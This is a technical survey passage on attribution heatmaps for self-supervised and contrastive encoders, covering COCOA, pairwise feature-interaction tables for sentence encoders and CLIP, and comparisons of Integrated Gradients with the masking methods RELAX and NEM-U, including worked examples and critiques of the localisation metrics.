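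The arithmetic is simplest with inner products instead of cosines, a variant that Lin and colleagues also test. For the saturating encoder from the previous section, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the matrix M has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the average embedding is (2, 2) for the corpus and (0, 3) for the foil, the weights are (2, −1) and the attributions are (4, −1). If the foil's average is (1, 0) instead, the weights are (1, 2) and the attributions are (2, 2). Changing only the foil therefore changes x₂ from evidence against the corpus to evidence for it.

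Using an embedding as its own weights gives a large weight to any coordinate that is large for every photograph. The foil also solves this problem, because such a coordinate contributes about equally to both averages and so gets a weight near zero in q. With inner products, rotating every embedding or adding a constant to all of them leaves the attributions unchanged. With cosine similarity, only rotation is sure to leave them unchanged, and they are still unstable when the baseline's embedding is very short.

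The foil average is an estimate if the foil is a random sample. When no coordinate is negative, as in a pooled ResNet embedding, about 1,060 foil images are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with probability 0.99. Lin and colleagues used 1,500 foil images and found that the number hardly affected the results. A corpus of one image could work well, and corpora of 20 or more gave similar scores. Images contribute to the corpus term in proportion to their number, so if 90 of 100 dog pictures show greyhounds, the greyhounds supply 90% of it.

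### How well the contrast works

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on a SimCLR encoder for ImageNet, a SimSiam encoder for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained with labels to find abnormalities in bone X-rays. Each corpus held 100 training images of one class, and the foil was a random sample of the training set.

They scored the heatmaps with a linear classifier on the embedding (for the X-rays, the network's own last layer). The deletion test works like Arrighi and colleagues' faithfulness test, with a blurred copy in place of the deleted pixels and the corpus class's probability as the output, so a low area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from the blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a high area is better. These are the Integrated Gradients results for images of the same class as the corpus:

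| Target | SimCLR, insertion | SimCLR, deletion | SimSiam, insertion | SimSiam, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.362 | 0.136 | 0.403 | 0.249 | 0.631 | 0.513 |
| The same, minus the foil | 0.377 | 0.125 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.690 | 0.453 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.377 | 0.147 | 0.355 | 0.249 | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| COCOA | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.386 | 0.230 | 0.807 | 0.330 |
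| Random pixels | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

All four targets use cosines, so the first row differs slightly from Crabbé and van der Schaar's method. On SimCLR, adding either a foil or a corpus alone raises the insertion score by 0.015, while adding both raises it by 0.060. COCOA has the best score in every column except SimSiam insertion. Across all three attribution methods and both choices of image, COCOA scores best in 35 of 36 comparisons.

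The image can also come from a different class than the corpus, which tests whether a method can find, for example, the pixels of a dog picture that look most like a cat. For the X-rays, COCOA's insertion score is 0.647, compared with 0.394 for similarity to the image itself and 0.406 for random pixels. On ImageNet, the average probability of the corpus class rises from about 0.05% with random pixels to 0.17% with COCOA, a clear relative gain that still leaves almost all of the probability on other classes.

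The comparison favours COCOA because COCOA receives 100 examples of the class that the test measures, while similarity to the image itself receives none. The linear classifier's own class score would be a stronger baseline, but it is missing from the main tables. COCOA also needs labels in this experiment, since somebody has to know which pictures show dogs. It needs far fewer than a classifier does, and none when the corpus is a single picture from a search.

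Lin and colleagues studied SimCLR's transformations by using each original photograph as a single-image corpus and altered copies of it as inputs. For an English springer spaniel, the heatmaps highlighted the face in every copy that the classifier labelled correctly. After a 90-degree rotation, which SimCLR's training did not include, the classifier predicted "llama" and the heatmap highlighted the body. Lin and colleagues describe the face as the feature that preserves the class. This is plausible for this dog, but the target measures similarity to one photograph, not to a class.

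Text can also serve as the corpus. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to place the embeddings of a photograph and its caption close together. With the caption "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus and the same caption with Q in place of P as the foil, COCOA separated a bee from a flower and a mountain from the clouds. The caption is in effect a class label that the text encoder converts into weights. The demonstration covers six photographs and has no localisation scores.

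Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA produces a heatmap even if the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus. A simple precaution would be to check that γ is higher for new images of the corpus class than for foil images.

### A table of feature pairs

A COCOA heatmap can show that a dog's face makes a photograph similar to another picture, but not which part of the other picture the face matches. Möller and colleagues' method attributes the similarity to pairs of features, one from each input. They developed it for Siamese encoders, which process two inputs with the same network and compare the embeddings. Their experiments use sentence encoders, transformers that turn a sentence into one embedding, so the features are tokens (words or pieces of words).

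The method starts from the matrix M of the previous section, the path-averaged Jacobian with each column multiplied by its feature's change from the baseline. Column i is a vector in the embedding space. It is the part of the embedding's movement that Integrated Gradients attributes to feature i, and the columns add up to the whole movement, $f(a) - f(a')$. For two inputs a and b, the method computes $M^a$ and $M^b$ and takes the inner product of every column of one with every column of the other:

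$$A_{ij} = \sum_d M^a_{di}\,M^b_{dj}, \qquad A = (M^a)^{T}M^b.$$

Two features get a positive entry if they move the embeddings in similar directions and a negative entry if they move them in opposing directions. The sum of the table follows from completeness, applied to each coordinate separately:

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} = \sum_d\Big(\sum_i M^a_{di}\Big)\Big(\sum_j M^b_{dj}\Big) = \big(f(a)-f(a')\big)\cdot\big(f(b)-f(b')\big).$$

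Take an encoder that simply adds up one vector per word, with (1, 2) for "old", (1, −2) for "new", (3, 0) for "house" and (0, 0) for padding, the filler token that serves as the baseline. The sentences "old house" and "new house" then have this table:

| | new | house |
|---|---|---|
| **old** | −3 | 3 |
| **house** | 3 | 9 |

The entries sum to 12, the inner product of (4, 2) and (4, −2). The matching nouns contribute most of it, and the opposed adjectives reduce it.

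The row sums are 0 for "old" and 12 for "house". Integrated Gradients would give the same two values for the first sentence if the weights were the change in the second sentence's embedding. "Old" lowers the similarity through "new" and raises it through "house", but its sum of zero makes it look irrelevant. With inner products, COCOA's attributions are the average of these row sums over a corpus minus their average over a foil. This averaging loses the details of the individual reference images.

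The extra detail takes more computation because the general procedure for a table needs every row of M for both inputs. Many of the gradients can be computed in parallel, and each takes less computation if the calculation stops at a late layer instead of going back to the input.

### When the baseline's embedding is not zero

The table's sum equals the similarity $f(a)\cdot f(b)$ only if the baselines contribute nothing. Multiplying out the sum gives

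$$f(a)\cdot f(b) - f(a)\cdot f(b') - f(a')\cdot f(b) + f(a')\cdot f(b').$$

Suppose the word encoder also adds (1, 1) to every embedding, including the padding embedding. The two sentences now have the embeddings (5, 3) and (5, −1), with an inner product of 22. The table is unchanged and still sums to 12, because 22 − 8 − 4 + 2 = 12. The remaining 10 comes from the three terms that contain a baseline (8 + 4 − 2).

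To remove these terms, Möller and colleagues use the shift from the previous section, with padding as the reference input, and replace cosine similarity with the inner product. Both changes alter the similarities the encoder produces, so the researchers fine-tune the encoder using the new score on a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

For their best model, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, a drop they call modest. Both figures use cosine similarity, but the explanation in the table is of the inner product. When the adjusted model uses the inner product, the score that has an exact explanation, the correlation is 82.6, which is 5 points below the original 87.6. For RoBERTa, a language model without earlier training on sentence similarity, even the correlation using cosine similarity fell from 86.1 to 77.7. The fine-tuned encoder is also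 a different model from the one a user may have wanted to explain.

A later version skips the adjustment, so the sum is only approximate. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), this version works with any existing encoder, and its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. But a constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so the correlation can be high even when part of the total is missing.

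Treating each baseline's embedding as one more feature also gives an exact table without fine-tuning. In the example, this adds a row and a column for padding whose entries sum to 10, bringing the total to 22. Dividing every entry by the product of the two embeddings' lengths then makes the table sum to their cosine similarity. Möller and colleagues do not use this version. Its disadvantage is that part of the score is not attributed to any word, though the user can see how much.

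### Results for sentence encoders

Möller and colleagues applied the exact version to 1,000 sentence pairs. In one example, the table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other and matched the word "coffee" in both. Pairs of nouns and verbs were especially common among the largest entries overall.

The choice of layer affects what the table can show. At the eleventh layer of their best model, 38% of the entries were negative, while at the output layer 95% were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. The tables for two earlier layers showed it lowering the similarity, but the table for the output layer did not. Earlier layers are closer to the original words, but the integral needs more steps there.

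Showing only the strongest matches in these tables can give a wrong impression of why a particular pair scored as it did. The largest 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, because positive and negative entries can nearly cancel and leave a total much smaller than its parts. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when 78% of the entries were included, which means reading 78 of the 100 numbers for two sentences of ten tokens each.

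### Captions and images

The algebra doesn't require the two encoders to be the same. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend the table to CLIP. (Moeller is the Möller of the sentence experiments.) They use a black image and a row of padding tokens as baselines. Each entry pairs an image patch with a token. The calculation starts at the second-last layer of each encoder and uses 50 steps. At that layer, the representation of each patch or token already contains information from its neighbours, so an entry does not belong strictly to one place in the image or one word.

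Here the researchers assume that the three baseline terms are close to zero, rather than shifting the embeddings or fine-tuning the model to make the sum exact. CLIP's training gives no reason to expect this. Its loss compares the similarities within a batch through a softmax, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, and a black image could have a clearly positive similarity to every caption.

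The table has 1,960 entries for an image with 196 patches and a ten-token caption, and 38,416 for two such images. These are too many to read individually, so the user selects some words, or a box in one image, and software adds up the matching entries to make an ordinary heatmap. The selection specifies which object the heatmap should show, which the encoder alone does not specify.

Moeller and colleagues tested this with the pointing game on about 3,500 captioned COCO images, selecting the caption's word for an object that appeared only once. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the highest attribution fell inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for pairs, reached 54.6%, and multiplying the patch and token embeddings directly reached at most 38.1%.

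Interaction-CAM does the same calculation in a single step at the actual inputs, with zeros as the baseline for the hidden activations. The 24-point lead suggests that following the path helps, but the two methods' baselines also differ, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The results for a second dataset, Flickr30k, are less reliable because the paper lists identical Interaction-CAM scores for two models.

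The score depends on the model as much as on the method. A CLIP model trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, scored 63.3% on COCO, and fine-tuning it on COCO captions raised this to 83.2%. Before fine-tuning, the average share of positive attribution inside the box was 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards. About half of the worst cases came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. A heatmap that spreads beyond the box may still be correct, as with the butterfly and its leaf.

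Moeller and colleagues also examined images containing two different objects, both mentioned in the caption. The entries between a word and its own object summed to a positive value in 97.1% of cases, and those between a word and the other object summed to a negative value in 65.6%. They conclude that CLIP penalises mismatches as well as rewarding matches.

However, the sign of an entry depends on the baseline. In the word example, "old" and "new" have an entry of −3 when the baseline is padding. Suppose the baseline for the second sentence is instead "big house", where "big" has the vector (0, −3). Replacing "big" with "new" then moves the embedding by (1, 1), and the entry with "old" becomes +3. A negative entry therefore means a feature lowers the similarity compared with a particular alternative. A reader would not think of padding as that alternative.

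Stronger evidence comes from changing one word of a caption so that it names the wrong object. Subtracting the old entry from the new one cancels the caption's baseline in an additive encoder like the one above, and should reduce its effect in CLIP too. In 100 hand-made examples, the attribution between the word and the original object's box fell in 95.2% of cases, as did the similarity score. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases but the attribution in only 74.1%, so the drop in similarity often didn't appear in the attribution for the object that no longer matched.

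## Integrated Gradients compared with masking methods on the same encoders

Label-free Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path of images, while RELAX hides random parts of an image and measures how much the embedding's direction changes. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller and colleagues (not the Möller of the sentence-encoder experiments) compared the two approaches on four encoders, three of them self-supervised. They also introduced NEM-U, a masking method that needs no random masks once trained.

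### How NEM-U works

NEM-U stands for Neural Explanation Masks with a U-Net. A U-Net is a network for outlining objects. Its first half shrinks an image to a coarse grid, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again with help from the first half's intermediate layers. In NEM-U, the frozen encoder serves as the first half, and only the decoder learns. It has 9 to 10 million parameters. Training repeats these steps:

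1. Run an image x through the frozen encoder f and keep its intermediate activations.
2. Let the decoder turn them into a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. Multiply the image by m to get the highlighted part, and by 1 − m to get the rest. Embed both.
4. Adjust the decoder to lower the loss.

The loss depends on two cosine similarities. Write p for the similarity between the embeddings of the highlighted part and the whole image, n for the similarity between the embeddings of the highlighted part and the rest, and $\bar m$ for the mask's average value. The intended loss is then

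$$\mathcal{L} = -(\lambda_1 - n)\,p + \lambda_2\,\bar m.$$

The decoder therefore looks for a small mask that preserves the embedding's direction and leaves nothing similar behind.

The two-map example shows why n is necessary. We again assume that darkening a position lowers its activations in proportion, and use the paper's settings, $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. A mask that shows only the top left gives the embedding (2, 0), so p is 0.55 and $\bar m$ is 0.25. A mask with the value 0.1 everywhere gives (0.2, 0.3), which has the same direction as (2, 3), so p is 1 and $\bar m$ is 0.1. Without n, the losses would be −0.58 and −1.40, so the faint mask would have the lower loss although it highlights nothing. But the part of the image that the faint mask leaves out has the same direction too, so n is 1 and the loss rises to −0.40. The top-left mask leaves out only the dog, whose embedding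 is at right angles to the cat's, so n is 0 and the loss stays at −0.58.

The formula in the paper has $\lambda_1 + n$, which would reward the faint mask. The text around it describes a penalty, so the sign is probably a misprint.

Møller and colleagues chose the two λ values by looking at masks and keeping the settings that made them sparse and coherent. This builds a human preference into the method before its masks are compared with human annotations. They describe NEM-U as robust to these settings, but in their own results for SimCLR on VOC, halving $\lambda_2$ lowers the relevance mass from 0.710 to 0.534.

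The masks also depend on the decoder's training images. Each encoder and dataset had its own decoder, trained on 2,501 VOC images or 10,000 COCO images. For SimCLR, the average mask value was 0.21 on VOC and 0.06 on COCO. Some of that difference may come from COCO's smaller objects, but decoders trained on different images could also give different heatmaps for the same image and encoder.

### The 2024 results

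The encoders were three ResNet-50s, trained with labels, SimCLR and SwAV, and a vision transformer trained with DINO. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and saliency (the plain gradient) all used the label-free target, the inner product with the image's own embedding. The researchers tested every method on 1,000 images from each dataset, merging all the human-drawn boxes in an image into one marked area. These are the VOC results:

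| Method | Rank, labels | Rank, SimCLR | Rank, SwAV | Rank, DINO | Mass, labels | Mass, SimCLR | Mass, SwAV | Mass, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.584 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.568 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.585 |
| Saliency | 0.555 | 0.508 | 0.489 | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.489 | 0.547 |
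| RELAX | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.761 | 0.599 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.642 |
| U-RELAX | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.726 |
| NEM-U | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.749 |

Integrated Gradients scores below all three masking methods for every encoder, including on COCO. Its relevance rank there ranges from 0.476 to 0.540, compared with 0.665 to 0.725 for RELAX and 0.562 to 0.644 for NEM-U.

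RELAX always has the highest relevance rank and NEM-U the highest relevance mass. NEM-U's training pushes its mask values towards zero or one, so the masks mark out a region but give little information about the relative importance of the pixels inside it. Møller and colleagues report both scores because they know of no measure that is fair to both kinds of heatmap.

Integrated Gradients scores in the middle on sparseness. For SimCLR on VOC, it scores 0.551, compared with 0.368 for RELAX, 0.649 for NEM-U and 0.660 for U-RELAX.

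The differences in speed are much larger. On one graphics card, an explanation took 2.048 seconds with RELAX, 0.072 with Integrated Gradients, 0.011 with Gradient SHAP, 0.007 with saliency and 0.002 with NEM-U. Gradient SHAP is more than six times as fast as Integrated Gradients, and their relevance ranks never differ by more than 0.002.

NEM-U's time excludes decoder training. Training on VOC for ten epochs with three embeddings per image takes about 75,000 forward passes, as many as RELAX needs for 25 images with 3,000 masks each. Backward passes and the decoder add to this, but NEM-U's total time, including training, should still fall below RELAX's within about a hundred images. It would take many more images to fall below that of Integrated Gradients.

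Using the embedding as the weights doesn't clearly improve on equal weighting. In the original RELAX experiments, which weighted all coordinates equally, the relevance rank for SimCLR on VOC was 0.472 for Integrated Gradients and 0.536 for the plain gradient. Here it rose to 0.530 for Integrated Gradients but fell to 0.508 for the plain gradient. The two studies used different samples of images, so only an experiment with both weightings on the same images could show which is better.

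Two methods that need little compute complicate the ranking. Karjauv and Albayrak found that the plain average of the feature maps outscored RELAX on SimCLR and SwAV, but the NEM-U study didn't include it. For DINO, the appendix reports results for the transformer's attention map, which shows how strongly the classification token attends to each patch. Its relevance rank on VOC is 0.687, well above the 0.576 for Integrated Gradients.

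### What the localisation scores establish

A correct heatmap can highlight areas outside the marked object. If an encoder takes 40% of its evidence from the background, a perfect heatmap has a relevance mass of 0.6, while a method that ignored the encoder and highlighted only the object would score 1.

Møller and colleagues conclude from NEM-U's masks that the supervised encoder concentrates on an animal's face and ears, DINO on the whole animal, and SimCLR and SwAV on both the object and the background. If they are right about SimCLR, an accurate heatmap of it should lose points for covering the background. The low scores of Integrated Gradients on SimCLR could then partly reflect accurate heatmaps, although the study doesn't show that they highlighted the parts of the background SimCLR uses.

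The encoder also affects the score directly. In *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), the overlap between attention maps and VOC objects (shared area divided by total area covered) was 45.9% for a DINO vision transformer and 27.3% for one trained with labels on the same data. A score can therefore rank methods on one encoder, but a higher score on another encoder doesn't mean the method works better there.

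The chance level is unknown, as in the original RELAX experiments, because Møller and colleagues do not report how much of each image the boxes cover. Chance on VOC is presumably no higher than 0.489, the lowest VOC score in the table, but Integrated Gradients on SimCLR, at 0.530, may be close to it.

A heatmap can score well without using the image. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed bright spot in the centre of every picture. It beat every attribution method they tested on two measures of overlap, average precision and intersection over union, because the objects in their ImageNet photographs are large and central. The NEM-U study used VOC and COCO, which are more varied, but it did not include this control.

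Smooth heatmaps have a further advantage in relevance rank. Suppose an object covers 100 of an image's 400 pixels, and the encoder uses only 30 pixels along the object's edges. An accurate heatmap gives those 30 high values and leaves faint noise elsewhere. The score is the fraction of the 100 highest-valued pixels that fall inside the object. These include all 30 edge pixels and 70 others that rank high only because of noise, of which about 13 fall inside the object, so the accurate heatmap scores 0.43. Blurring it until it fills the object would raise the score to nearly 1.

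RELAX's smooth heatmaps get this benefit automatically. But smoothness can't explain everything. The accurate heatmap in the example would still have a relevance mass close to 1, because the noise is faint. Integrated Gradients has a relevance mass of only 0.536 for SimCLR on VOC, which means much of its attribution lies outside the boxes. Blurring its heatmaps to RELAX's resolution and scoring them again would show how much of the gap in relevance rank comes from smoothness.

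Results from classifiers are another reason not to assume that masking is better in general. Nishankar and colleagues applied 14 established methods to ten networks, with a class score as the target. The methods included RISE, the masking method for classifiers that RELAX adapts. In the pointing game, Integrated Gradients beat RISE on three networks, including ResNet-50 (0.92 to 0.82), tied on one and lost on six, including the vision transformer ViT-B (0.64 to 0.73). SmoothGrad matched or beat RISE on all ten. Small differences mean little with about 100 images per network, but the pattern suggests that noisy gradients partly explain why Integrated Gradients lost to RISE on some networks. The NEM-U study does not include a label-free version of SmoothGrad. Smoothing made almost no difference to equally weighted gradients in the original RELAX experiments, so it might not help here either.

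### Tests that use the encoder

Masking tests that measure the shift in the embedding need no human annotations. A keep test keeps only the highlighted parts of the input, while a deletion test removes them, and the two can give different results.

The appendix of *Finding NEM-U* reports a keep test for three masking methods, but not for Integrated Gradients. The test multiplies the image by the mask and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and masked images. The score is this similarity divided by the mask's average value. For SimCLR on VOC, NEM-U scores 4.33, with a similarity of 0.90 and an average mask value of 0.21. U-RELAX scores 4.20, and keeping a random half of the pixels scores 1.36.

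NEM-U has an advantage in this test because its training maximises the same similarity. The score also favours small masks because it divides similarity by mask size. On COCO, NEM-U's score for SimCLR rises to 14.09 even though the similarity falls to 0.82, because the average mask value is 0.06. A mask that kept 1% of the image would score 30 with a similarity of 0.3. Comparing masks of equal size would avoid this bias towards small masks.

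The same table also includes the inverse of NEM-U's mask, which serves as a deletion test. Surprisingly, for SimCLR on VOC, the image without the highlighted parts has a similarity of 0.93 to the original, higher than the 0.90 for the highlighted parts alone. SwAV shows the same pattern, with 0.95 and 0.90. For DINO, removing the highlighted parts lowers the similarity much further, to 0.68.

The SimCLR result doesn't prove that NEM-U highlighted the wrong region. The inverse mask keeps about 79% of the image, and an encoder may get the same information from several places. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, removing either one may hardly change the embedding, although the encoder responds to both. A deletion test can therefore miss any feature that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. Any one of the substitutes is enough to pass a keep test, so that test can't show whether the encoder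 also used the others.

The embedding may also move simply because the altered picture looks unnatural, as with the speckled CIFAR-10 images. Keeping a random half of the pixels lowers SimCLR's similarity to 0.68, much further than deleting the region NEM-U marks as important. This is partly because more of the image is removed, but the scattered black pixels probably affect the embedding too. That effect would distort a comparison between Integrated Gradients and RELAX. Integrated Gradients often highlights scattered pixels, so deleting them could move the embedding a long way even if they carried little information. RELAX highlights smooth regions, and deleting them leaves a more natural picture. Crabbé and van der Schaar's deletion test, in which Integrated Gradients moved the embedding furthest, didn't include RELAX.

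The heatmap also depends partly on what replaces the hidden pixels. Møller and colleagues trained a second set of decoders with random noise in place of black. On VOC, the relevance mass fell from 0.823 to 0.503 for the supervised encoder but rose from 0.710 to 0.751 for SimCLR. They see no clear advantage to either replacement. A test with several replacements would be more convincing than one with black alone.

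Another appendix test reverses the order of Integrated Gradients and RELAX. The researchers made heatmaps for the embedding of a ResNet-50 classifier and computed their monotonicity scores. NEM-U scored 0.568, Integrated Gradients 0.512, Gradient SHAP 0.505, RELAX 0.463, U-RELAX 0.441 and saliency 0.400. Unlike the monotonicity test in the original RELAX experiments, this one uses the output of the network being explained. The test is limited because a class score depends on only one direction in the embedding, so a heatmap could be right about the embedding and wrong about the class. The network also learned from labels, so the result may not apply to SimCLR or DINO.

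Measures of this kind may not separate methods at all on some networks. Nishankar and colleagues found that Faithfulness Correlation, which compares attributions with the drop in a class score after masking, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of network and method they tested. They explain these low values by modern transformers' tolerance of missing regions. They compare the averages with the spread between single images (0.23), which overstates the uncertainty, because an average over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.023. A few of the differences may be real, but they are too small to be useful.

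Randomisation tests, like the one Bertolini and colleagues ran on a classifier, change the encoder's parameters instead of the image. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the encoder learned. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm and colleagues used a faster version that compares how spread out the maps are before and after randomisation. But they applied it to uncertainty maps, so their results don't show whether the importance heatmaps of Integrated Gradients or RELAX would pass.

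Passing the test would be weak evidence, because a heatmap that changes can still highlight the wrong places. The test can also be too strict. A convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, so a correct heatmap of it may look much like a heatmap of the trained network.

### Newer work and newer encoders

The 2024 figures are for encoders that were already three or four years old. The closest later comparison is in *REPEAT* (December 2024), where Wickstrøm and colleagues used the label-free target again with a different localisation score. On VOC, RELAX scored 0.86 for a ResNet-50 and 0.85 for a vision transformer, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.55. On COCO, RELAX scored 0.71 for both networks, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.52 and 0.41.

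This supports the finding that RELAX localises better than Integrated Gradients, but both networks were trained with labels, and several of the researchers had also worked on RELAX and NEM-U. The gradient method guided backpropagation matched RELAX's 0.86 on VOC with the ResNet-50 but scored only 0.47 with the transformer. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from 13 methods and eight classifiers that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. They also found that Grad-CAM and its relatives had an apparent advantage when evaluated with boxes, but much of it disappeared with pixel-level outlines.

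A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of label-free Integrated Gradients, RELAX and NEM-U on DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3. *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates its features with linear probes, object discovery and tracking, none of which tests a heatmap. Attribution studies of such encoders often add labels. *Finer-CAM* (2025), for example, trains a linear probe on DINOv2 and explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, explains the predicted class. These results can't confirm or overturn a ranking of label-free methods.

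*Less is More* (2025) reports deletion and insertion tests on CLIP, which matches images with text, and ImageBind, which also handles sound and other data. It notes that Integrated Gradients does comparatively well on ImageBind. *NEMt* (Møller, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) adapts NEM-U to use labels, training the masking network to explain a chosen label in lung X-rays and photographs of skin.

*HiLRP* includes a label-free target, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. Nishankar and colleagues hold the embeddings' lengths constant and pass the similarity backwards with layer-wise relevance propagation. They applied this to six transformers with the same design but different training, and concluded that the training task determines what the heatmaps highlight. This compares encoders under one method, so it doesn't show whether the method is better than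 Integrated Gradients or RELAX.

Localisation scores are probably less reliable on the newer encoders. *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes a finding by Darcet and colleagues that some vision transformers, including DINOv2, store information about the whole image in a few patches with little content of their own, such as plain background. An accurate heatmap of the patches in a late layer could therefore highlight an empty patch of sky, which would lower its localisation score. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, extra tokens with no position in the image, to hold this information instead.

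Removing the registers to study their function has the same problem as blacking out pixels. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that setting registers to zero makes these networks seem more dependent on the registers' content than they are.

Object outlines also leave out positional information. *INSID3* (2026) finds that when patches are compared between images, DINOv3 gives high similarities to those at the same place in the frame, even when their content differs. Removing this positional component improved DINOv3's matching of corresponding object parts by 3.1 to 6.6 percentage points, but DINOv2 gained very little. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also lists positional and background features in DINOv2, alongside features for objects, shapes and textures.

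Positional information could affect the two methods differently. *What DINO saw* (2026) cites evidence that some artefacts in transformer features resemble the network's features for an all-zero input. Integrated Gradients with that input as its baseline might leave such artefacts out, because they are present at both ends of the path. RELAX compares whole embeddings, so an artefact that remains under every mask would raise all the similarities and shrink the differences between pixels. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it could change the ranking on DINOv2 and DINOv3 in either direction.
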